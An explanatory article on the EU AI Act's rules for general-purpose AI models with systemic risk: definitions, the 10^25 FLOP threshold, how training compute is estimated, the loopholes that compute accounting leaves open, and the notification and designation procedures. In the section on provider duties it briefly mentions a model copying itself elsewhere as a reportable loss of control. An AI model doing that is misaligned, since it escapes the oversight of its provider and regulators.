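# Notification, rebuttal and designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

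## What is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applications. Chapter V covers the models underneath those products, which are large trained networks that a company can build into many systems. Anyone who supplies such a model in the EU must write documentation and keep a copyright policy. The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and requires much more of their suppliers, because harm from such a model could spread through the products built on it.

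The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk mostly by how much computation went into its training, so a model can be classified before anyone has tested it. The Act presumes that a model ranks among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. This threshold will wrongly include some models and miss others, so the legislators added a procedure for correcting errors. The developer must report a model that exceeds the threshold, but may argue that it does not belong in the class. The European Commission may add a model that the threshold missed, and that model's developer may later ask the Commission to reassess it.

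### Who decides, and on what reading of the law

The Commission, the EU's executive, makes all of these decisions. Under Article 88, it alone supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, and it does so through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems but do not decide whether a model belongs in the class. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change this arrangement or the definitions, classification rules and fines described below. Its only change to Chapter V concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

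The European Commission sets out its reading of the rules mainly in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It approved them in draft on 18 July 2025 and reportedly adopted them formally on 19 November 2025, as C(2025) 7719. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently should expect to defend that reading to the Commission, which can fine it.

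### The definitions

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies whether the company sells access over the internet or lets people download the model. It excludes models still in research, development or prototyping, before any release.

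The Act says that a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" but gives no test for it. The Commission thought it unworkable to list the tasks a model would have to master, so its guidelines offer an indicative criterion instead. A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language (including computer code and speech), or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on a large amount of data, and one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, treats a model of that size as general. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation. Some of the smaller models it had first used as reference points came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it decided that they were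 poor examples of what the Act was meant to cover.

The criterion has exceptions in both directions. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to turn speech into text. The model produces language and exceeds the compute threshold tenfold, but it is not a general-purpose AI model because it performs only one task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still a general-purpose AI model if it can perform many different tasks. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capability. It chose compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because it reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single number.

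The obligations also depend on who counts as the provider and what counts as one model. The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The provider need not be based in the EU. Purely internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, at least where the model is essential to a service that the company sells to others in the EU, or where its use affects the rights of people there. The Commission starts from the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a network acquires its general abilities, and treats everything the same provider later does to the result as part of the same model. A release under a new name may therefore legally be the same model as one already on the market.

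Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities "match or exceed" those on record for the most advanced models. The Commission does not tie this standard to a fixed level of skill and expects it to rise as models improve, so a model could stop being one of the most advanced without changing. The 10^25 figure, however, stays the same until the Commission amends it.

Under Article 3(65), a risk counts as systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning that it can pass from the model into products other companies build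 on it. Recital 110 gives examples such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and easier access to chemical or biological weapons. An older European Commission Q&A describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or from others with an equivalent impact.

These definitions are nearly circular. A model enters the class because it has high-impact capabilities, and systemic risk is defined as risk specific to those capabilities. This has a practical use, because on the Commission's reading, a provider that shows its model lacks high-impact capabilities has also shown that the model presents no systemic risk.

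### Two routes into the class

A general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of the two conditions in Article 51(1). The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, has the same wording as the original Act.

Under point (a), a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Under point (b), a model is also classified this way if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a), taking into account criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, its autonomy and the number of its users.

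Article 51(2) presumes only that a model above the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities. A model with those capabilities is automatically classified as having systemic risk, and the provider then has to demonstrate that it poses none. On paper, at least, a provider can therefore dispute both that its model has these capabilities and that a model with them poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes models above the threshold as presumed to pose systemic risk, which is adequate for a short fact page but leaves out this distinction.

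The wording of point (a) also leaves unclear whether providers must notify the European Commission of highly capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company might, for example, train a model so efficiently that it performs as well as the best models available with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That model would have high-impact capabilities, and nothing in point (a) requires the presumption to apply. In its answers to frequent questions, the Commission says that it does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or take on the extra duties unless it has designated their model. In practice, then, point (a) works as a compute test, and the Commission has to find highly capable models below the threshold itself, through point (b).

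The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act. This is a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block within three months. An undated Commission fact page describes the threshold as under review, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. Changing the 10^23 criterion doesn't require a delegated act because that criterion appears only in the guidelines.

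### From notification to reassessment

Article 52 sets out the procedure. If a company plans a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, it knows before training starts that the model will pass the threshold, because it has to reserve the computing power in advance. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will.

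The company may file a rebuttal with that notification, giving "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. Unless and until the Commission accepts those arguments, the model remains classified as having systemic risk, and the company must meet the obligations that come with that classification.

A second company has trained the efficient model described above, with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and has not notified the Commission. The Commission can still designate the model, which means deciding that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. If the first company had not notified the Commission of its larger model, the Commission could have designated that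 model too.

The second company may ask for a reassessment of its designation once six months have passed. Its request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again. Companies can therefore use rebuttal for models that reach the compute threshold and reassessment for models that the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria. Both kinds of model should appear on the list that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

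### What the label costs a provider

Article 53 already requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model do harmful things. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. The legal text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, extends this duty to risks from developing, releasing and using the model, so the provider must start this work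 before release. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

The European Commission considers the duty to report serious incidents to cover serious security breaches, including the loss of control over a model's parameters through theft or because the model copies itself elsewhere. Providers must also keep assessing and reducing risk for as long as the model exists. They can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, or by other means if they can explain to the Commission why those are adequate. A recital to the European Union's 2026 amendments makes clear that following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

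Systemic-risk classification adds more obligations for a company that releases its model under a free and open-source licence than for other providers. Such a company is normally exempt from preparing technical documentation, providing information to downstream companies and appointing an EU representative. It loses all three exemptions once its model is classified as having systemic risk. It must have a copyright policy and a training summary in either case.

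Under Article 101, a provider can be fined up to 3% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. Classification adds duties that a provider can be fined for neglecting, starting with notification, but it does not raise the maximum fine, which is the same for providers of ordinary general-purpose models.

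## How is training compute counted?

A company has to estimate how much compute went into its model before it can know whether the extra duties apply. The Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and includes a recital on what the total should cover, but it gives no method for estimating it. The European Commission provides one in an annex to its guidelines.

The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For the 10^23 criterion, which helps to show whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider counts cumulative compute, which also includes work outside the training run, such as generating training data. The two totals for one model can therefore differ, and only the cumulative total matters for systemic-risk classification.

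### Two ways to estimate it

Providers may choose their own method. The European Commission describes two, one based on the hardware and one based on the design of the model. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where

- C is the training compute in FLOP;
- N is the number of GPUs (the processors that companies generally use to train large models) or other chips;
- L is how long they run, in seconds;
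- H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second;
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips actually achieve.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 GPUs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), which is the Commission's own figure for the Nvidia H100, and average utilisation is 40%. Then

C = 10,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

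That is about three times the threshold, and the run passes 10^25 on its thirtieth day. The company may be unsure of its utilisation in advance, but this hardly matters here, because the run would reach the threshold even at 13% utilisation.

If the number of chips changes during training, the company applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. If it mixes chip types, it uses an average peak, weighted by the number of chips of each type. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. Because many chips can do more 8-bit operations per second, the company should use the peak for the number format it trains in.

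The architecture-based method starts from the model's design. Training consists of forward passes, in which the network makes a prediction, and backward passes, which determine how to adjust each parameter. The provider multiplies the number of passes by the number of operations in a full pass, forward and backward. For some large language models this simplifies to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). The 6 is made up of about 2 FLOP per parameter per token in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition, and about 4 in the backward pass.

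A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the threshold. D includes repetitions. One of the Commission's sample models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission enters this as about 10 trillion tokens.

The short formula holds only for large, dense models built on the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so using its total parameter count gives far too high a result. For a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP if P is the total and 3.6 × 10^24, the realistic figure, if P is the active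 number. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the draft it published for comment that April, defined P as the active parameters. The July text defines P as all parameters but limits the formula to dense models, for which the two numbers are the same. The provider of a mixture-of-experts model therefore has to count operations per pass or use the hardware formula.

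The Commission's definition of "large" looks like a mistake. A model counts as large if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input context, the text it can process at once. With a context of 128,000 tokens, one twelfth is about 10,700, and any general-purpose model has far more parameters than that. The scaling-laws paper that the Commission cites for the formula instead compares the context with the width of the network's layers. That comparison does restrict when the formula applies, because processing a long context adds operations that 6 × P × D leaves out. A provider that trains on very long texts should not rely on the short formula just because its model passes the Commission's test.

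A company with the data for both methods can check one against the other. The European Commission did this in its April draft for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The architecture formula gave 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP and the hardware formula gave about 2.1 × 10^22. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*) suggest using such agreement to verify what providers declare. They also warn that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures and that the field needs standardised methods. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the work of the expert pool behind this series of studies informed the guidelines.

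### What goes into the total

Either formula gives a reliable result only if the provider applies it to the right activities. Recital 111 mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of data). The European Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too fast. Its general rule is that providers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and what to exclude.

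| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? | Reason the Commission gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | It directly contributes to parameter updates |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider had to generate all the samples to select the best |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
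| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing) | No | They only diagnose and do not enhance capabilities |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments in synthetic data generation | No | They help only through lessons that people learn |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | None |
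| Training reward models and value functions | No | None |
| Recomputing activations | No | It only saves memory |

Synthetic data is training material that another model, or an earlier version of the same one, has produced. It can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that 6 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the 70-billion-parameter example are private synthetic text from a model with 400 billion parameters. Generating text takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the data cost

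2 × (400 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Adding this to the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training gives about 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the 6 trillion tokens came on top of the original 15 trillion, the company would also have to count the training on them, and the total would be about 1.4 × 10^25. Discarded samples count too, so a company that generated 12 trillion tokens and kept the better half as part of its 15 trillion would have to report about 1.6 × 10^25.

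A provider that buys synthetic data, or generates them with another company's closed model, often can't tell how much compute they took, because it knows neither the size of the generating model nor how many samples the seller discarded. In April the European Commission acknowledged this problem and proposed to accept reasonable estimates with a documented method. It left that passage out of the July text, so these providers have to rely on the general margin of error. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) suggest that developers could estimate the compute used from context and the market price of compute. This would give at least an order of magnitude, though the price also includes the seller's profit.

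The exemption for public synthetic data is easy to exploit. If the company in the example published its 6 trillion tokens, its total would fall from 1.1 × 10^25 back to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP without any change to the model. The Commission doesn't say whether the data must already be public when training starts, or whether the exemption covers data that the provider itself released. Casper and colleagues also favour leaving out open resources, partly because records of their origin are often unreliable. But they suggest that regulators may want to keep counting anything the same developer released shortly before development began (for example, within six months), which the Commission's list doesn't do.

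Failed experiments can also be hard to distinguish from rejected samples. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. If an experiment in generating synthetic data fails and the company discards the results, the Commission counts none of that compute. A company that produces ten batches of data and uses one could call the other nine rejected samples or failed experiments, and would have good reason to choose the second description because it lowers the total. The April draft had a simpler rule, which excluded research, small test runs and the tuning of settings before the large pre-training run.

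Casper and colleagues want regulators to count all the computation a developer uses to produce the finished system. They argue that any narrower standard encourages developers to shift work into the uncounted categories, and they criticise earlier proposals for leaving out recomputation and abandoned branches of development. Their case is weaker for recomputation. Companies often delete activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass, to save memory, then calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating all of them takes about 2 more FLOP per parameter per token, so excluding this work omits at most a quarter of the training computation, none of which makes the model more capable. Excluding abandoned branches could omit much more, and those branches may well have shaped the final model.

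The Commission counts more safety work as training compute than Casper and colleagues would. They would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold doesn't discourage them. The Commission exempts testing but counts all fine-tuning, because it updates the model's parameters. Safety fine-tuning could therefore, in principle, push a model from just below 10^25 FLOP to above the threshold.

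### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring process rates the attempts, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In its April draft, the European Commission listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the ratings are based on people's judgements, among the activities that count towards training compute. In July it referred to the technique only indirectly, by excluding from the count the training of reward models (networks that score a model's answers) and value functions (networks that predict how well an attempt will turn out).

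Most of the computation in reinforcement learning counts under the general rule. Updates to the model's parameters are explicitly included. Generating attempts also contributes to the model's capabilities, and an attempt is in effect private synthetic data, so a provider should also include the attempts it discards. If a company generates ten attempts of equal length for each one it trains on, it spends about 20 FLOP per parameter on generation for every token it keeps, and another 6 on training. The short formula, 6 × P × D, would miss most of this computation because it includes only the 6 FLOP for training.

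It is less clear whether the compute used to score attempts counts. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run it, which can be considerable if the reward model is large and scores every attempt. Since the scores directly shape the parameter updates, the general rule suggests that running the reward model counts.

The Commission also excludes the training of these auxiliary models "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". Companies sometimes build the value function into the same network as the model they are training. Training the value function then changes the model's parameters, and the Commission elsewhere requires providers to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The two instructions conflict in that case, and the Commission doesn't say which prevails.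 The cautious choice is to include the shared computation.

### The 30% margin of error

Providers often have to estimate training compute before training is complete, so the European Commission accepts an estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) lists the 30% margin among the notable changes from the Commission's April text, which offered only a presumption that approximations were valid if they changed the result by less than 5%.

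Suppose a company estimates its model's training compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the estimate is accurate to within 30%, as the Commission requires, the true figure may lie between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The model may therefore be above the 10^25 threshold even though the estimate is below it.

The Commission doesn't say which point in that range is decisive. Under the Act, the presumption depends on the compute actually used, so the margin can't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. The margin allows for honest errors of estimation. A company whose best estimate is 1.04 × 10^25 can't report 8 × 10^24 on the ground that it is within 30%, because that isn't its best estimate. A company that really expects 8 × 10^24 should keep tracking its compute during training and replace the forecast with measured figures as soon as it has them.

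The uncertain zone starts at about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because a figure 30% higher would reach the 10^25 threshold. Trained without private synthetic data, the 70-billion-parameter model is safely below this zone at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With that data, its best estimate is above the threshold, but the true figure could be as low as 7.8 × 10^24. Providers in this zone need the clarity that Erben and colleagues ask for on what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold.

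### The distillation gap

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the parent or teacher. The student can gain some of the parent's abilities with much less compute than it took to train the parent. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent from the student's total.

A student model with 8 billion parameters might train on 15 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion tokens of private text generated by a parent model with 400 billion parameters. Training the student takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the parent's text takes 8 × 10^23, so the provider's total is about 1.5 × 10^24, far below the threshold. If the parent also trained on 15 trillion tokens, its own training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The student's provider reports none of that compute, even though the student learned from the parent's text.

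What a provider must count also depends on how it uses the parent to make the student. If the provider builds the student from a trimmed copy of the parent's weights, the Commission's rule on pre-existing weights applies and the whole 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP counts. If the student learns only from the parent's outputs, the parent's training doesn't count. A provider can also train the student to match the probabilities that the parent assigns to each possible next token, which requires running the parent over the training text. Running it over all 15 trillion tokens would alone take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission doesn't mention this method, but the general rule seems to include this computation, which would put the student over the threshold.

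Casper and colleagues call this omission the "distillation loophole" and consider it the most important one to close. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of 6 million dollars. They say that its developer produced it partly by distilling the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, and that the budget leaves out the cost of training R1. The example shows how far narrow accounting can understate a project, but it concerns money, and Casper and colleagues don't measure how much capability a student model inherits from its teacher. They credited the Commission's April draft with counting teacher models, although that draft didn't mention distillation by name. The Commission took the opposite position in its July text, a position they also attribute to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies.

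The Commission gives no reason for the exclusion, but there are practical arguments for it. A company that distils another company's closed model usually can't find out how much compute the parent's training used. Counting all of the parent's training compute towards every student would also bring many small models above the threshold, including some that learned only a narrow skill. Neither argument applies well to a company that trains a very large parent, keeps it in-house and sells only the student. That company knows the parent's compute exactly, and may have trained the parent mainly to distil it.

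The Commission counts a provider's own later work on a model as part of that model, which may close part of the gap. It lists distillation among the techniques that blur the line between one model and another, so it could argue that a student is a later stage of its parent when the same company makes both. But a student with its own large pre-training run looks like a separate model under the same guidelines. The exclusion also applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This phrase probably means only that nobody has to count the same training twice. Read literally, it would let a provider leave out a model's own earlier training once the model learns from its own outputs, but the Commission requires providers to include compute that directly updated the model's parameters.

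## When must a provider notify the Commission?

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or the provider learns that it will. For a large training run, the provider nearly always learns that the model will meet the condition before it does, so in practice the two weeks start on the day the provider learns this.

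According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the date is this early so that the AI Office can anticipate these models and providers can start talking to it sooner. The recital describes early notice as especially important for models planned for open-source release, because compliance measures may be harder to put in place afterwards.

A provider must notify the Commission but does not need its permission, so it can continue training without waiting for a reply. EU law requires a conformity assessment before certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for employment decisions, reach the market, but it has no equivalent requirement for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK can learn from Anthropic's Mythos*.

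### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission expects providers to make their first estimate of training compute before the large pre-training run starts. It reasons from the recital that a provider who plans the run and allocates compute beforehand already has the figures for an estimate. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

The guidelines require slightly less certainty than the Act before a provider must notify. Under Article 52(1), the time runs from when "it becomes known" that the model will meet the condition. The Commission thinks a notification may already be due when the provider can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and will probably extend it by a third if early results are good. The company can foresee that the model will probably pass the threshold,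 but doesn't yet know that it will. Under the Act's wording, the company could wait until it decides on the extension, but under the Commission's it may have to notify before training starts.

The company from the previous section, which runs 10,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days at 40% utilisation, has an easier case. Here is its timetable with dates added.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the notification |
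|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 January 2027 | The company reserves the chips and estimates 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | The two weeks begin |
| Monday 25 January | | Last day to notify |
| Monday 1 March | The large pre-training run starts | |
| Tuesday 30 March | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | The model now meets the compute condition |
| Tuesday 13 April | Two weeks have passed since the crossing | A notification on this day is 78 days late |
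| Saturday 29 May | The run ends | |

The company could reserve the chips on 11 January, put off the calculation until 26 February and claim that it had until 12 March to notify the Commission. That argument is weak because anyone who has reserved that many chips for that long can do the multiplication in a minute. Two weeks is also only the outer limit, so a company with its figures ready on 11 January would struggle to explain why sending them on 25 January was "without delay".

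### If the first estimate is below the threshold

A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify, but the Commission expects it to monitor its actual and expected compute closely during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle, including after release.

Suppose a company estimates that training a model will take 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, trains it and releases it in June 2027. On Monday 11 October it approves another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning for an improved version, which it will sell under a new name. The European Commission treats this as the same model, so the expected total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the company must notify by 25 October, even if the additional training won't pass the threshold until December. A company that counted compute separately for each product name would miss this deadline. By the same reasoning, a provider that has already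 notified should not have to notify again for each new version.

How to count compute is less clear when a company develops two versions of a model side by side. If each adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the same 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, each has taken 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but together they have taken 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission's broad idea of a model suggests adding everything up. Its general rule on compute suggests counting each version separately, because training one contributes nothing to the capabilities of the other. For the same reason, the second reading fits the purpose of the threshold better.

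### What to send, and how

Article 52(1) requires the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the condition. The European Commission asks in particular for two things:

- the estimated compute, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25;
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information.

The company in the timetable would report 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and explain that it used the hardware formula. It should also say where the 40% utilisation figure comes from, since that is the least certain input. A provider with an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 has to notify, but after rounding it reports 1.0 × 10^25, which looks exactly at the threshold. Giving the unrounded figure in the description of its method would make clear that the model is above it.

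Because a rebuttal has to accompany the notification, a provider may have to write it before the model exists.

Providers must submit the notification through EU SEND, a platform that the Commission says ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions. An authorised representative can submit the documents on a provider's behalf. *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Commission web page that accompanies the guidelines, offers technical instructions for the platform. The page cites Articles 51(2) and 52(2) for notifications, although the duty to notify is in Article 52(1).

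The same page mentions a template and an explanatory notice in all EU languages without naming the template's subject. These are probably the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which concerns the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish. That template is no use for a notification, and the Commission does not appear to have published a separate form for one. On its fact page, the European Commission directs providers who need to notify to a dedicated AI Office mailbox and says that practical guidance is available. A provider should write early, since nothing in Article 52 pauses the two-week deadline while it waits for an answer.

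If a provider misses the deadline, the Commission can designate the model itself and may fine the provider.

### When another company modifies the model

Companies often take an existing model and train it further. Under the Act, this can produce a new model with a new provider, but the Act sets no test for when it does. The European Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

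If the modifier can't be expected to know how much compute that was and can't estimate the amount, it uses a fixed limit instead. For an original with systemic risk, the limit is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose AI model, it is one third of 10^23. The July text refers to this rule as paragraph 60 in several places, but the criterion is in paragraph 63 and the fallback in paragraph 64. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a University of Trento summary of the guidelines enacted that November, describes the same criterion and fallback.

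If the original is a model with systemic risk and the modifier becomes a provider, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission, with the same information and within the same two weeks, and take on the duties of Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The modifier's ordinary documentation only has to cover its own changes and the data it used for them.

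The rule gives surprising results for large models:

| Original model | Limit for the modifier | Modification | Must the modifier notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, known | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| 10^26 FLOP, known | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP, unknown to the modifier | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, known | 4 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, known, not designated | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | No |

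The company in the first row does not have to notify the Commission, even though it modifies one of the largest models available with twice the compute that would bring a model trained from scratch into the systemic-risk class. The company in the fourth row has to notify after using a quarter as much compute as the first company on a much smaller model.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. If the 10^26 model is dense and has a trillion parameters, the short formula puts the modification of 2 × 10^25 FLOP at about 3.3 trillion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text would take only 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A fixed limit would therefore cover the company that modifies the large model but not the other, although both used the same data. This is a fair argument for treating modifiers equally, but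 a weaker one about risk, because a model can learn a great deal from 3.3 trillion tokens, and an addition to a very capable model may matter more than the same addition to a modest one.

The first and third rows differ only in whether the modifier knows how much compute the original model took. A company that knows the figure was 10^26 FLOP doesn't have to notify, but one that can't find out does. The original developer could therefore spare its customers the duty by telling them the figure. Modifiers also have a reason to prefer high estimates of the original model's compute, since a modification of 2 × 10^25 FLOP stays within the limit if the original took at least 6 × 10^25.

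In the last row, neither company has to notify the Commission, although a single company that did the same work would have to. The modified model has taken 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the company that modified it used less than one third of the original's compute and so doesn't count as its provider. The original developer's model remains at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This gap can arise whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

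The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a modification using less than a third of the original compute significantly changes the model. The legal test includes a change in systemic risk, and a company might cause such a change with far less compute by training a model specifically to attack computer networks. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies become providers "specifically when" a modification uses more than one third of the original compute. A company that relied on that sentence would have a good answer if it were accused of failing to notify.

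For the one-third rule, the guidelines refer to the narrower of the Commission's two definitions of training compute, so a modifier that generates a large private data set would not count the compute used to generate it. But the fallback for models with systemic risk is a third of a threshold that does include such compute, so the modifier's compute and the threshold are counted differently.

It also matters who made the modification. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service, the developer keeps control of the weights. The Commission thinks this control may be an important factor, so the modification may count as the developer's and be added to its total.

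The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking. A company can also become the provider of someone else's model without modifying it. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded use of its model on the Union market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the Commission regards the second company as the provider. That company would have to notify the Commission of a model it did not train, and may have to estimate the training compute without inside information.

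### Highly capable models below the threshold

Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption of them. Read literally, the duty therefore also covers the efficient model from the first section, which was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and matches the best available models. However, until the Commission adopts a delegated act with other thresholds or benchmarks, it recognises only two triggers: training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

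The Commission has some support for this in recital 112, where the two weeks run from the moment a model meets the requirements "that lead to the presumption". It also has the practical argument that a two-week deadline needs a start date. A provider can say when it passed 10^25 FLOP, but it can hardly name the day its model matched the most advanced ones, because it may not know what competitors' models can do and the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model.

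The argument against the Commission rests on the wording of Article 52(1), which does not mention compute. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot replace its text. The Commission also contradicts the guidelines in its own summary of the article, on the page with the consolidated text, where it describes the duty as arising when a model "meets the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". That summary has no legal force, but it is the natural reading of the provision.

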